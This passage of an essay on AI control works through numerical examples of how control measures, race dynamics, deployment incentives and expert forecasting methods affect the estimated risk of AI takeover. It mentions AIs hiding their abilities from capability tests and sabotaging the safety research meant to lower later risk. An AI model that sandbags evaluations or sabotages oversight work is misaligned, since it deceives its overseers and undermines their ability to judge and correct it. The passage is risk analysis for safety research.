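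Because the later risk matters so much, a company may do well to accept more early risk to reduce it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses when to pause development under a plan like Greenblatt's Plan C. The roadmap favours accepting some risk of losing control at earlier stages, rather than stopping as soon as the next AIs might be too capable to control, to have more time to make the eventual handoff to AIs safe. In the example, letting the early risk rise from 7% to 10% would be worthwhile if it reduced the later risk by more than 2.5 points, to below 21.9%.

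### When the net effect is zero or negative

In the example, fully implemented control has no net effect if the delay it causes raises the later risk from 24.4% to 30.1%. If companies accept the same delay but achieve only half the benefit, a rise to 27.4% is enough to cancel that benefit. Poorly run control can therefore be worse than none if most of the delay comes from having the system at all and most of the safety comes from running it well.

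Gan's model includes a case in which safety rules increase the risk in this way. The rules restrict the pace of AI development and are not control measures. One slows the leading country whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling, and the other makes its researchers use AI models that are some months out of date. Without a rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older models lower it to 68%. With a rival racing six months behind, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the older models raise it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the AIs are most dangerous, so the rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

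Under a third rule in the model, the computing power for more safety research is taken from serving customers. This doesn't slow the leader, and the global risk falls from 80% to 57%. The same distinction probably applies to control. A company that frees up computing power for monitoring by serving fewer customers can keep its lead, at least for as long as it can afford the lost revenue, but a company that makes its researchers wait may lose its lead.

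Gan's results assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. If the rival's takeoff continues regardless, the global risk is 99% with or without the third rule.

Control could also increase the risk by making a company willing to use a more dangerous model. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a similar problem with alignment, which it calls the "dangerous valley". Because other people bear much of the risk, a system can become safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it while still being too dangerous for deployment to benefit society.

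For example, suppose a company refuses to use a model with a 14% early risk and stays with an older one whose early risk is 2%. Control measures then halve the new model's early risk to 7%, so the company uses it. The early risk the company faces rises from 2% to 7%, and the total risk rises from 25.9% to 29.7%, even though the control measures worked as intended.

This objection applies only to a company that would otherwise have held back from using the model. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that people used to assume nobody would deploy an AI with a more than 5% chance of scheming, and that this isn't clearly true. If companies would use the model anyway, control doesn't push them into the valley. The objection is strongest for the most careful companies, which are also the most likely to implement control well.

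### How far to trust the inputs

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a more careful way to combine such judgments. They break a risk into a sequence of steps, ask experts to estimate each one, and calculate a range for the total. They argue that predictions in words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numerical ones, and therefore less useful for improving a forecast. The same criticism applies to Redwood Research's claim that control would "substantially reduce" risk.

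In their procedure, each expert makes an estimate alone, then discusses it with the others and may revise it. Each also gives the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the truth lies between them. Greenblatt gave his 35% in conversation, without going through such a process or giving a range.

A more formal process would help, but it can't supply missing evidence. Murray and colleagues warn that experts' estimates can reflect personal biases, and that few people may know both AI and the particular risk well. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. In one check, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with many past attacks to compare against. The same test probably wouldn't work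 for takeover, since a reviewer would have little reason to object if somebody changed 14% to 20%.

Agreement between experts is also only limited reassurance because, as Murray and colleagues point out, two methods can agree and both be wrong. They can check their cybersecurity predictions by looking for real attacks, but a takeover forecast can't be checked that way until it is too late to use the result.

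Personal estimates also depend on what a forecaster is used to. In a comment on *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris said that a 10–20% chance of takeover felt fairly low to him because his own estimate of the risk from AI had once been far higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people more pessimistic than he was. If he had spent that time with people who put the risk at 1%, 10–20% might have felt alarming.

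Breaking a forecast into parts makes each part easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues warn that experts may imagine different events when they estimate different parts. The combined estimate may then not describe any coherent scenario. The calculation above has this weakness because it takes a halving of risk that was meant for a data centre and applies it to the risk of world takeover.

### When the same optimism enters several inputs

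A forecaster who is optimistic about one input will often be optimistic about the others. If the errors were independent, some would probably cancel out. Suppose one person thinks control can reach 70% of the 35% risk and remove 80% of what it reaches, and that companies will implement it fully. Another thinks it can reach 10% and remove 20% of that, and that companies will achieve half of the benefit. The first expects the risk to fall by 19.6 percentage points and the second by 0.35. Their estimates differ by a factor of 56, though they differ by at most a factor of seven on any single input.

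Averaging the inputs of different forecasters can make things worse. Here are two invented ones, with different starting risks:

| | Early risk | Part of it that control removes | Later risk | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 6% | 80% | 10% | 4.3 points |
| Pessimist | 22% | 20% | 40% | 2.6 points |
| Average of each input | 14% | 50% | 25% | 5.3 points |

The averaged inputs almost match those in the main example. They give a larger fall in risk than either forecaster expects, because they combine the pessimist's view that early AIs are dangerous with the optimist's confidence in control. The two forecasters' own answers average only 3.5 points.

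Murray and colleagues avoid this error by simulating the risk many times and taking all the inputs for each run from a single expert. This preserves the connections between that expert's beliefs. The method doesn't help if all the experts share a bias, as people who work together may.

Some errors affect several inputs at once, even if the forecaster has no particular bias. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that underestimate what an AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI hid its abilities. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. The researchers expect the probability of such an underestimate to "dominate any other parameter" once somebody includes it in the model. If an AI under control were more capable than its tests showed, the early risk would be higher and the safeguards weaker than they looked. The AI might also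 sabotage the research that was supposed to lower the later risk.

### Careless developers and misaligned AIs

Implementation and misalignment are probably also correlated. A company that rushes its control measures is likely to rush its alignment work too, so the AIs that most need control may belong to the companies that implement it worst.

Suppose one of two companies will build the first dangerous AI, and each is equally likely to do so. The careful company's early risk is 7%, and it achieves 90% of control's possible benefit. The careless company's early risk is 21%, and it achieves 10%. The averages are again 14% and 50%. Control removes 3.15 points of early risk at the careful company and 1.05 at the careless one, an average of 2.1 points, whereas calculating from the averages gives 3.5. If the later risk is 24.4% in both cases, the total risk falls to 33.4%, compared with 32.4% if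 one uses the averages.

Murray and colleagues handle such cases by adding the shared cause to the model. Here a forecaster would first estimate how likely each kind of company is to be in the lead, then estimate the early risk, implementation and later risk separately for each. Greenblatt does part of this with his range of plans, but he has not published how much control would reduce the risk within each plan.

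Control could also be strongest where the AIs are most misaligned, in which case using averages would understate its benefit. A company that finds signs of misalignment may strengthen its control measures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their incidents in 2026. A careless company may also be too far behind to build the first dangerous AI.

Greenblatt seems to expect the less comfortable pattern. In a separate interview, he told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers had focused too much on overly optimistic worlds, and that desperate, reckless ones are "where a lot of the risk lives". In the example, raising the careless company from 10% to 20% of the possible benefit would remove as much early risk as raising the careful one from 60% to 90%.
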